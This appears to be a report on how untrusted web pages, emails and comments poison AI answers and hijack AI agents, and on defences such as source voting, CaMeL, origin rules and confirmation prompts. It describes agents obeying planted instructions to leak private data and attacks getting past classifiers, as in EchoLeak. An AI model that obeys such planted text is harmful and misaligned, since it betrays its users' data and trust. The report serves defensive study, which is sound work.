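MITRE records the harm separately, with entries for financial, reputational, societal and user harm. It also has an entry for attackers who register web addresses that models make up, which covers fake login pages hosted at those addresses. A single incident can need separate entries for how the text arrived, what the model did and who was harmed.

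### One problem or several

All these attacks on AI systems depend on content from people the user and developer have no reason to trust. Huntress therefore groups false web pages, prompt injection and poisoned training data as "AI poisoning". There is a good case for treating them together, because one comment can contain both a planted claim and a planted instruction, as the Palewing comment does, and the same retrieval system may deliver both. The preference manipulation attacks show that a seller can switch from giving the model instructions to praising the product and still get it recommended. A developer deciding which sources a system should read has to consider planted claims and instructions together.

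But an investigator can't tell from the broad name "AI poisoning" what to do first. After a false phone number appears in an AI answer, the investigator has to find the pages that carry it and warn people who may have called. After an email makes an assistant leak files, the investigator urgently needs to find out what the assistant had read and where the data went.

Separate names also make statistics more useful. OWASP compared its 2026 ranking with records of real incidents for the first time, and Invicti quotes its conclusion that the experts' vote and the data did not always match. Prompt injection came first in the vote despite relatively few recorded incidents. If analysts counted every scam number in an AI answer as prompt injection, the incident count would be much higher, but they would learn little about how often agents obey strangers. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in the announcement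 of the new list (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk that an agent has too much power to act. That finding is relevant to EchoLeak and the browser attacks but has little to do with a false number that a person dials.

Names can also be too narrow. Luo and colleagues list publishing a new page and editing an existing forum thread as separate attacks. This distinction is useful for deciding whether to block new websites, but it makes no difference to a customer who has already called the number.

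"Untrusted content" works as a general heading for most incidents, which can then be divided by whether the content was believed or obeyed. Even a clear label does not settle who has to act. For example, most of the security teams at the impersonated companies turned the Dark Sourcery researchers away.

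## Defences against false claims

Before anyone dials a false phone number for Palewing, a forum has to leave up a comment containing it, a search engine has to return the thread, and a model has to repeat the number. Any of the three could stop it, but Palewing doesn't control them.

### Search spam rules and AI answers

Google's spam policies ban many of the techniques in the earlier cases, including hidden text, cloaking, links posted in forums to improve a page's ranking, and pages that hackers add to other people's sites. They also ban fake contact details for real businesses. Automated systems look for violations, and Google's staff sometimes review a site and impose a penalty called a manual action. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

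Demoting a page can protect AI answers as well as search results, because Google's AI answers use only pages that are eligible for its ordinary results. If Google drops the Palewing thread, AI Overviews should no longer retrieve the false number from it. But an answer engine that uses another index can still find the thread, and Google's users lose any honest advice it contains.

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers in its search engine. According to PPC Land (2026), the update added no new rules. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A person who plants a page to influence an AI Overview therefore breaks the rules even if nobody clicks on the page.

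That month the BBC reported that misleading pages could still influence AI answers. The search specialist Lily Ray told the BBC that, until better systems exist, people should assume someone is manipulating them. Ticong (2026) adds in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google's task is getting harder because it keeps giving AI answers a larger place in search.

The BBC also found signs of change. According to India TV, researchers noticed that chatbots sometimes add warnings, say they have little confidence in an answer, or leave out questionable sites. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, so these signs don't show how much less often planted claims now succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain their defences to the BBC. Meanwhile, manipulators are moving to social media, influencers' posts and video.

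Some manipulative pages are hard to penalise because everything on them is true. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies pages rewritten to suit an answer engine's preferences. Fact-checking finds no errors in them, and the statistics and quotations that attract the engine also appear in good pages.

GEO Defender is a defence with two parts. A small ranking model learns from examples to place a rewritten page below both its original and another honest page on the topic. The model that writes the answer then receives written advice on using sources, which another model compiled by comparing successful and failed defences. In tests with seven rewriting methods and five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the use of honest evidence stayed at 94.12% of its former level. The defence helps most against professional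 promoters. A plain comment with a false phone number may have none of the features that the ranking model learns to recognise.

### Blocking a link and blocking a phone number

Browsers protect people from some harmful pages that search engines miss. Chrome and Firefox, for example, check web addresses against Google's Safe Browsing list of known dangerous sites and, if they find a match, show a full-page warning before the user sees the page. This works only after someone has identified the site as dangerous, and cloaking can delay that.

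A blocklist still works when a chatbot supplies the link. If ChatGPT sends someone to a fake download page for CrystalDiskMark, the browser can check the address against the blocklist when the person clicks. The answer engine could also check the address before including it in the answer.

Browser checks can't stop a scam that uses a phone number, because the caller can dial it without opening any of the attacker's pages. Blocking the page that contains the number is also a poor remedy if the page is on a university site or a large forum, because most of the site is legitimate. An engine could refuse to print numbers that have been reported as scams, but scammers can change numbers, and the attackers in Dark Sourcery disguised theirs with emojis.

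### Letting the sources vote

Another defence tries to keep planted pages from deciding the answer even when some get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version, RobustRAG. An ordinary answer engine gives the model all the retrieved pages together, so one planted sentence can affect how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each page, or small group of pages, and then combines the answers.

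Suppose an engine retrieves ten pages about Palewing's customer line. Nine give the real number and the forum thread gives the false one. The real number wins a simple vote by nine to one. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the thread isn't in the model's input when it answers from the other nine pages.

Suppose a traveller wants the phone number of Palewing's lost-property desk at a small airport. Only three pages list a number, and the attacker wrote two of them, so a majority count would pick the false one.

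A simple vote doesn't always work in RobustRAG, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. One of its methods extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and shortlists the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from the shortlist without seeing the pages again. For short questions, the researchers required a keyword to appear in a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever was fewer. In the Palewing example, that rule is more lenient than a majority vote.

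| Pages with the real number | Pages with the false number | Winner of a simple vote | Numbers on RobustRAG's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Real | Real only |
| 8 | 2 | Real | Both |
| 2 | 1 | Real | Both |
| 1 | 2 | False | Both |

When both numbers reach the shortlist, the model has to choose between them, and the defence no longer guarantees the right answer.

The researchers mostly tested one planted page among ten. RobustRAG with the small model Mistral-7B correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote on the planted page. In simulated attacks with planted claims or instructions, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% in some tests without the defence.

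Voting leaves niche questions exposed because there may be few honest pages that answer them. Xiang and colleagues write that a reliable answer is possible only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. Pages that don't address the question can't help. If an engine retrieves eight general pages about Palewing and two planted pages with a lost-property number, the planted pages cast the only two votes.

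### Later versions of the vote

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system writes the final answer from the largest group of pages with no contradictions. If two groups are equally large, it uses the one with higher-ranked pages, on the assumption that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the results.

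Shen and colleagues' method worked better than RobustRAG for long answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to write biographies and had another model score the results out of 100. Without an attack, their method scored 80.1 and RobustRAG 61.2. When the lowest-ranked of ten pages contained planted instructions, the scores were 79 and 61.4, while an undefended system fell from 81 to 9.8. The researchers report similar trends for planted false claims.

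Their main proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved pages, so it doesn't cover the lost-property example, where the two planted pages agree with each other and form the largest group. The preference for high-ranking pages can also help an attacker who posts a false claim in a popular Reddit thread, because the claim benefits from the thread's ranking.

The method also depends on planted text contradicting genuine text. Two different phone numbers for the same desk are likely to conflict. But a page recommending the invented dating app SilverPath doesn't necessarily contradict one recommending Hinge, because both can be good apps. A vote may therefore be better at protecting a single fact than a list of recommendations.

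This checking costs the engine's operator money and can make the user wait. With ten pages, ReliabilityRAG needs ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra answers by converting the pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It compares small combinations of pages and looks for a cluster containing more than half of them.

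The guarantee requires most combinations of pages to be free of planted text. Ten pages form 45 pairs, of which 28 (62%) are clean if two pages are planted. If three are planted, only 21 pairs (47%) are clean, so the guarantee fails. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one benchmark with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned.

### Many pages from one source

A vote also fails if one person can cast many votes. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients so that AI assistants will cite them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The median account on Bilibili, one of the three, had nine followers,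 so the articles could hardly have relied on loyal readers.

Some pairs of accounts regularly published articles under the same titles on different platforms, a median of 32 minutes apart. A system that treats these pages as independent counts the same advertiser several times. Nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, cited pages linked to the network. Its accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages may be genuine coverage.

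For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles. Many called the client the king in a hierarchy of bicycle makers with "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles, which is a narrow majority if each page counts equally.

Tang and colleagues recommend that engines treat pages from a coordinated group as one source. Suppose six copied pages give a false number for Palewing and four independent pages give the real one. An engine that counts pages would favour the false number by six to four, but if it counted the copies as one source, it would favour the real number by four to one. The engine first has to recognise the copies, which is harder if the attacker has rewritten each one.

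The assistants named the client in 52% of answers to a set of 14 questions about the network's clients, but clients that published more articles were not named more often. The study shows that assistants use the network's pages, but it does not show how many recommendations the campaign caused.

### Blocking sources, warning users and verifying numbers

An engine can avoid some planted claims by ignoring whole categories of sites. This is easy for the operator, and blocking community sites barely lowered report grades in tests by Zhang and colleagues. However, readers lose first-hand advice and honest writers lose their audience. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, warns that a strict filter against promotion can penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products. A lenient filter favours companies that can produce large amounts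 of content.

An engine can also keep a weak source but show the user how weak it is. When Google's AI Overviews answered the bicycle question, it named another brand as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. For the lost-property desk, a useful label would show that only three pages give a number and none belongs to the airline. Such labels take the operator little effort, but the user has to read them and check the number elsewhere.

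Models may fail to detect when a label is needed. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on deliberately corrupted sources and found that they differed widely in how they handled conflicts between those sources and what they had learned in training. Moderate contradictions could do more damage than obvious ones, so a plausible false number may be more dangerous than an absurd claim.

For phone numbers, the engine can avoid the vote by using a record that the company controls. Palewing would prove its identity to the engine's operator and supply its number, and the engine would ignore any other number given for it. The operator would have to pay for identity checks, and each company would have to keep its record up to date. Without strict checks, a scammer could register as Palewing and have a false number labelled as verified.

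The record must also cover companies that have no phone line. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer who searched for a Swiggy care number and reached someone who asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request. A verified entry recording that Swiggy has no phone line could have prevented that call. At present, engines seldom give such an answer. In the few cases where the systems Seer Interactive tested gave no number, they typically said they lacked current information, said the company had no phone support or sent the user to the company's website.

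Verification suits facts that have an owner, such as a phone number or a web address, but nobody can verify a claim about the best dating app in the same way. Official records can still help with some questions about reputation. A regulator had penalised one of the GEO network's clients, a stock-advisory firm. The network published articles defending the firm, but 19 of 25 AI answers about its reliability mentioned the penalty.

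### Moderation where the text is planted

Deleting the planted text at its source protects users of every engine, but the site that hosts the text has to do the work. A large platform can pay moderators, while a small forum may depend on volunteers. Google acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of spam that users have posted, even though that spam can lead Google to demote their pages.

An account's history can reveal more to moderators than a single promotional sentence. Tang and colleagues flagged accounts that promoted several clients, copied titles from other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a check of 72 Bilibili accounts, this rule found 92.3% of those that belonged to the network, and 92.3% of the accounts it flagged did belong to it. One person judged the sample, so the figures are approximate. The rule would miss someone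 who posts a single Reddit comment.

Another advantage of screening accounts is that it does not depend on wording, which promoters can easily change. In December 2025, 50% of the titles of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili were rankings. A television programme exposed the use of such lists in March 2026, and by September their share had fallen to 18%. Titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common, and the number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall. A filter for rankings alone would have missed much of the later material.

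### What the impersonated company can do

A company that finds a false phone number in AI answers has to rely on others to remove it, because the fault is not in its own software. Suppose a customer complains to Palewing about a fraudulent call. Palewing first has to reproduce the answer and find the pages behind it. It then has to ask each site to remove the text, report the pages to the search engines and tell the operators of the answer engines. If the number is on a hacked university page, the university also has to repair its site, or the attacker can put the page back.

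Anyone can report a site to Google for spam, but Google says it uses the reports to improve its detection systems and doesn't promise to act on each one. It can demote a site that attracts many valid copyright complaints, and applies similar penalties for counterfeit goods. These measures may help Palewing against a copy of its website, but they are poorly suited to a single comment on a large forum.

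Removing the text may not change the answers immediately, and Palewing's customers can still call the scammers until the answers change. JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses*, a republished news article, quotes Google as saying it had "taken action" on several fake numbers. OpenAI said many of the pages ChatGPT had used were gone, but updates could take time.

Checking whether the problem is over also takes work, because answers vary. If an engine still gives the false number in 30% of its answers, and each answer is independent, the chance that five test questions all produce clean answers is

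0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Palewing would therefore wrongly conclude about one time in six that the number had gone. Requiring ten clean answers would reduce that chance to about 3%. The company has to repeat the test at its own expense on every engine its customers use, although it neither wrote the false text nor runs the engines.

### China's action against paid manipulation

Rules against paid manipulation can target those who sell it as well as the pages that carry it. China has taken the clearest public action. On March 15, 2026, its annual consumer-rights broadcast exposed companies that used GEO to plant invented product information in AI answers. This was the investigation that featured the fictitious Apollo-9 fitness tracker. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that regulators and experts issued warnings afterwards.

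On April 30 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). A translated list of the campaign's targets, published by GMT8 Press, puts "malicious marketing using GEO" under AI data poisoning, together with tampering with training data. However, a GEO article can affect answers through live search alone, without being in the training data.

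The regulator announced its first results on July 6. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* names Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies involved, but does not connect them with GEO. A second bulletin, on September 2, again described malicious GEO marketing as data poisoning. The regulator does not appear to have announced a fine against a GEO vendor.

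Regulators in China can also use the country's advertising law, which requires advertisements to be identifiable. An unlabelled article that promotes a paying client is covert advertising even if everything in it is true, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the article misled an AI system. Tang and colleagues recommend applying the rule to the agencies and their pools of accounts, because removing one article leaves the rest of a campaign in place.

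The bicycle brand's campaign changed in the first days of September, around the time of the second bulletin. Of its 80 new articles, 71 did not use the ranking format. Many of these claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers and then presented the client's "real" position. The client's articles were still appearing, and the researchers can't tell whether the bulletin caused the change in format.

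## Defences against planted instructions, and why each attack needs its own

An email that tells an AI office assistant to leak data doesn't have to rank well in a search engine or get past a forum's moderators. Comparing sources doesn't help either, because the assistant only has to obey the email once for the data to leak. Developers can instead train the model to ignore planted instructions, or filter them out before the model reads them. They can also limit what the model can do, in case it obeys anyway. For agentic browsers, they can restrict which websites the agent may carry information between.

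### Training and filtering

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that Google trains Chrome's Gemini model on known attacks and steers it to follow the user's instructions over anything on a page. A separate classifier scans each page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it judges to be a planted instruction. The filter that EchoLeak's email got past was also a classifier.

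Developers publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives rates from mid-2026, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent without safeguards, per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards | 0.5% |
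| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 2.94% |

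The first two rows show how much the software around a model matters. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from almost a third of attempts to one in 200. A developer who builds a browser agent on the same model without those safeguards may get much less protection.

Anthropic calls another model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust up to that time on an external test of indirect injection.

The percentages don't show which company's models are safer, because the tests used different attacks and counted successes differently. The success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In OpenAI's tests on the older GPT-5.1, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's rates don't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

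*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attackers, who keep revising their text until something works, have defeated many filters that did well against fixed sets of attacks.

Filters can also block harmless pages. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five detectors on pages with and without planted instructions and found none that had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the planted instructions but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean pages, depending on the website. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the planted instructions.

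Even a low success rate leaves a problem of scale. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If 10,000 browser agents read the same planted comment and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect

10,000 × 0.005 = 50 hijacked agents.

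### CaMeL: a plan made before the data arrives

CaMeL is a design for assistants that still gives protection after a model has read and obeyed an attacker's text. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between a model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

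Willison explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The first model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
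3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule that reminders may go only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

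If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's booking confirmation to a stranger, the confirmation is not sent, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the instruction has no tools.

The attacker could instead trick the second model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the message there. CaMeL's labels are meant to prevent this by marking the attacker's address as untrusted, so the rule stops the message until the user approves it.

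This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks in areas such as banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who finds security policies hard to think through even after two decades in the field. The rules have to cover every way data can leave. EchoLeak sent data out in the address of an image, so a rule about sending email would not have stopped it.

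CaMeL also needs a request that is clear enough to plan from. If a user says "do what this email asks", the first model can't write the steps, because they are in the email it isn't allowed to read. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on AI agents succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content. People who want to save time are likely to make such requests.

### Why a false phone number gets through

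Suppose a user asks a CaMeL assistant for the phone number of Palewing, the fictional airline. The program searches the web, extracts a number from the results and shows it to the user. CaMeL allows the scammer's number through because it has the form of a phone number and the rules let the assistant show search results to the user who asked for them. CaMeL therefore works as designed but doesn't stop the user from calling the scammer.

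Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to prevent such cases, and give the example of an attack that makes an assistant summarise an email incorrectly without leaking anything.

Similar systems have the same limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planted instruction that makes an assistant praise a travel destination. The paper's system doesn't block it, because the instruction doesn't change the assistant's plan or leak private data. The praise is still labelled as untrusted, so a developer could show the user a warning. Using only trusted sources would prevent the attack, but it could make the assistant much less useful.

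*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a case closer to answer-engine poisoning. Its system, TACIT, completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one. In that test, the user asked to book one hotel, and a planted review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review. The paper treats this as a flaw in the benchmark's scoring, because public reviews are allowed to reach the user. That is reasonable when the user has already chosen a hotel, but someone still choosing might have followed the planted recommendation.

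### Origin rules for browser agents

The same-origin policy stops one website's code from reading another site's data, but an agent can read both sites and copy data from one to the other. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens and built a version of the policy for agents.

The researchers first had an agent handle private information on one page, such as a banking or pharmacy site. The user then gave the agent an ordinary task on a second page, where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. Most of the pages were imitations, so no real data was at risk. A run counted as a failure only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

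ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, failed in 99 of 150 runs. According to VentureBeat, the system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A good score on those attacks would have been weak evidence of how the model behaved in a browser.

Hand-written attacks on BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, succeeded far more often on imitation Google Forms (81% to 100% of runs) than on imitation Reddit pages (3% to 42%). The attacker controlled the whole form but only part of the Reddit page. The agent's task was also to fill in the form, so a request for one more detail probably looked normal.

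Data could cross between sites without an attacker. When one page embedded another and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page in a text box, the agent included the embedded page's private information every time. It did not do this when it visited two clean pages one after the other.

The researchers' defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin, meaning the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number of its web address. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the labelled texts it used and gives the new text their labels. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops the agent and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer.

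SOPGuard reduced the failure rate in BrowserOS to zero and made no detectable difference to how well the browser completed its tasks. It increased running time by 2% to 6%, and it needs extra model calls, which cost money.

The zero means that SOPGuard caught every forbidden transfer in the main tests before it happened. It doesn't show how real users would respond to the warnings. Wang and colleagues count a transfer the user approves as authorised, so they would not count a careless approval as a failure.

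SOPGuard also relies on a model to work out where a text came from, whereas CaMeL's interpreter tracks this as the program runs. GPT-5.4's labels closely matched human annotators', even with data from ten sites, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. An attacker can also try to mislead the model about a text's source. When the researchers tried this, the failure rate rose only slightly, though they accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

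Origin labels would not have stopped the Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because the planted message and the private conversations were on the same site.

### Chrome's checks on agent actions

In Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. If a user asks for a T-shirt and the agent proposes opening the user's email, the critic should reject the action as unrelated to the task. Parker says the design draws partly on CaMeL.

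The critic may not help if the agent picks a fake shop. Buying a jacket there looks like what the user asked for, and the critic doesn't see the page, which might show signs of fraud.

Chrome's design also limits which sites the agent can read for a task, and which of those it can act on. The agent doesn't receive the contents of embedded pages from sites it isn't allowed to read, and a separate check has to approve each new site. To stop the agent from hiding private data in a web address, Chrome lets it open addresses the model has written only if they are known public ones.

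Google launched only part of this at first. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, early in 2026, that Chrome's agent could still read an embedded page from another site.

Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for showing a serious breach of these boundaries. A rule about which sites an agent may read is definite enough to test, but it is harder to say when a model's tendency to follow a persuasive page becomes a security flaw.

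### Confirmation and habitual approval

CaMeL and SOPGuard prompt the user when their rules can't settle a case. Chrome prompts the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

Debenedetti and colleagues warn of user fatigue. People who see many requests for approval may start to accept them without reading. Willison points out that even experts slip when they are tired, and gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Suppose SOPGuard catches 100 forbidden transfers and users approve 90 of its warnings out of habit. Then 90 of the transfers go through, although the detector made no mistakes. (These figures are invented.)

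False alarms make the habit worse. The simplest version of SOPGuard would label each new text with every site the agent had visited, and many harmless actions would then trigger a warning. This is the main reason SOPGuard tries to identify which sources the agent really used.

Even users who read the warning may not know how to respond. The warning can show that data is moving from one site to another, but an honest form may need the same data as a fraudulent one. VentureBeat quotes Willison's view that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to look out for signs of prompt injection.

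Attackers can also avoid the step that needs approval, as Zenity did by having Amazon's own assistant place the order.

### Which defence works against which attack

The table compares eight defences, including some from the previous section. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and tests described above, because nobody appears to have tested all these defences against all four attacks.

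| Defence | SEO poisoning | Answer-engine poisoning | Injection into a private agent | Browser hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting spam pages | Helps | Helps if the engine uses that index | No effect on email | Helps only with pages found by search |
| Comparing sources | No effect | Helps if honest sources outnumber planted ones | No effect | No effect |
| Training and filters | No effect | Helps against instructions, not claims | Helps | Helps |
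| CaMeL | No effect | No effect on false claims | Strong if the request is clear | Strong in principle, but hard to apply to open-ended browsing |
| Origin rules | No effect | No effect | Little effect on email and files | Strong between sites, no effect within one |
| Confirmation | Little effect | No effect if the victim acts | Helps if the harmful action needs approval | Helps if the harmful action needs approval |
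| Removing hidden text | Helps against hidden keywords | Helps against hidden instructions | Helps if the instruction is hidden | Helps if the instruction is hidden |
| Using fewer untrusted sources | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Comparing sources can settle a question such as what Palewing's phone number is, but it doesn't protect against a planted instruction to forward a booking confirmation. If an assistant reads ten emails and obeys the instruction in one of them, it leaks the confirmation regardless of what the other nine contain.

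RobustRAG's vote resisted planted instructions, but its model had no private data to send and no tools to use while reading. An assistant that could send email while reading might leak data before the vote.

Requiring the assistant to ask the user before it acts doesn't protect against a false phone number, because the user makes the call. If the assistant placed the call, it could ask first, but the user would probably agree, having just asked for the number.

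SEO poisoning has a confirmation step of its own, the Windows warning about unsigned programs, which Storm-2561 avoided by signing its installer.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons get around both training and CaMeL because their text arrives as the user's own request. A model trained to put the user's instructions first would tend to follow that text, and CaMeL would base its plan on it. A better defence is for the assistant to show the full prompt and wait for the user to send it.

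### Measures that help against several attacks

Some measures help against more than one attack, because the same text can reach several kinds of system.

Removing hidden text is the clearest example. Spammers use hidden text for keywords, and researchers have used it to conceal instructions from users of Bing Copilot, Notion and Claude in Chrome. None of this text would get through if the software passed on only what a person could see.

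A filter for hidden text would not stop an attacker from writing the text in plain sight. Neither Germain's article about hot dogs nor the false Emirates numbers needed hidden text, and EchoLeak's instructions read like ordinary office guidance. A strict filter would also remove useful hidden text, such as the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud.

Using fewer untrusted sources works against all four attacks in the table. An employer can have staff install programs from a company catalogue instead of from search results. An answer engine can leave out forums, an office assistant can ignore outside email, and a browser can leave embedded pages out of its summaries, as Firefox does. Each restriction takes away something people want, such as first-hand advice or help with a customer's email.

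The lists of dangerous sites that browsers use to warn people could also keep an agent from opening those sites, but they would not stop an attack that stays inside a trusted site.

Reducing an agent's access can remove one of the three conditions for a leak. This helps against prompt injection and the hijacking of agentic browsers, but not against answer-engine poisoning or SEO poisoning, where the user may still call a scammer or install a fake VPN client.

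### Who can put each defence in place

Search companies control rankings and can demote spam or ignore hidden text. Those that run answer engines can also compare sources and keep verified records of phone numbers, but none of these measures protects a company's mailbox.

Model developers can train their models to resist planted instructions, which benefits everyone who uses them. Whoever builds the product has to add the protections around the model. Microsoft could rebuild Copilot along the lines of CaMeL, but its customers can't. Likewise, origin rules have to come from the browser maker, because the browser controls what the agent can read and where it can type.

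An employer can choose which agents staff may use, which accounts those agents can reach and whether they may read mail from outside. These choices depend on the settings the vendor provides, and according to Ravia, no setting available to administrators would have stopped EchoLeak. Google Cloud now presents the critic and the limits on sites as protections for organisations that use Chrome's automatic browsing. Employers can't build such features themselves, but they can ask about them before buying.

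Users have the fewest technical options. They can sign out of sensitive accounts before letting an agent browse, or use a separate browser profile that has never been signed in to those accounts. They can also read the prompt behind an AI button before sending it. They can get a company's phone number from its own website, or a bank's from the back of their card.
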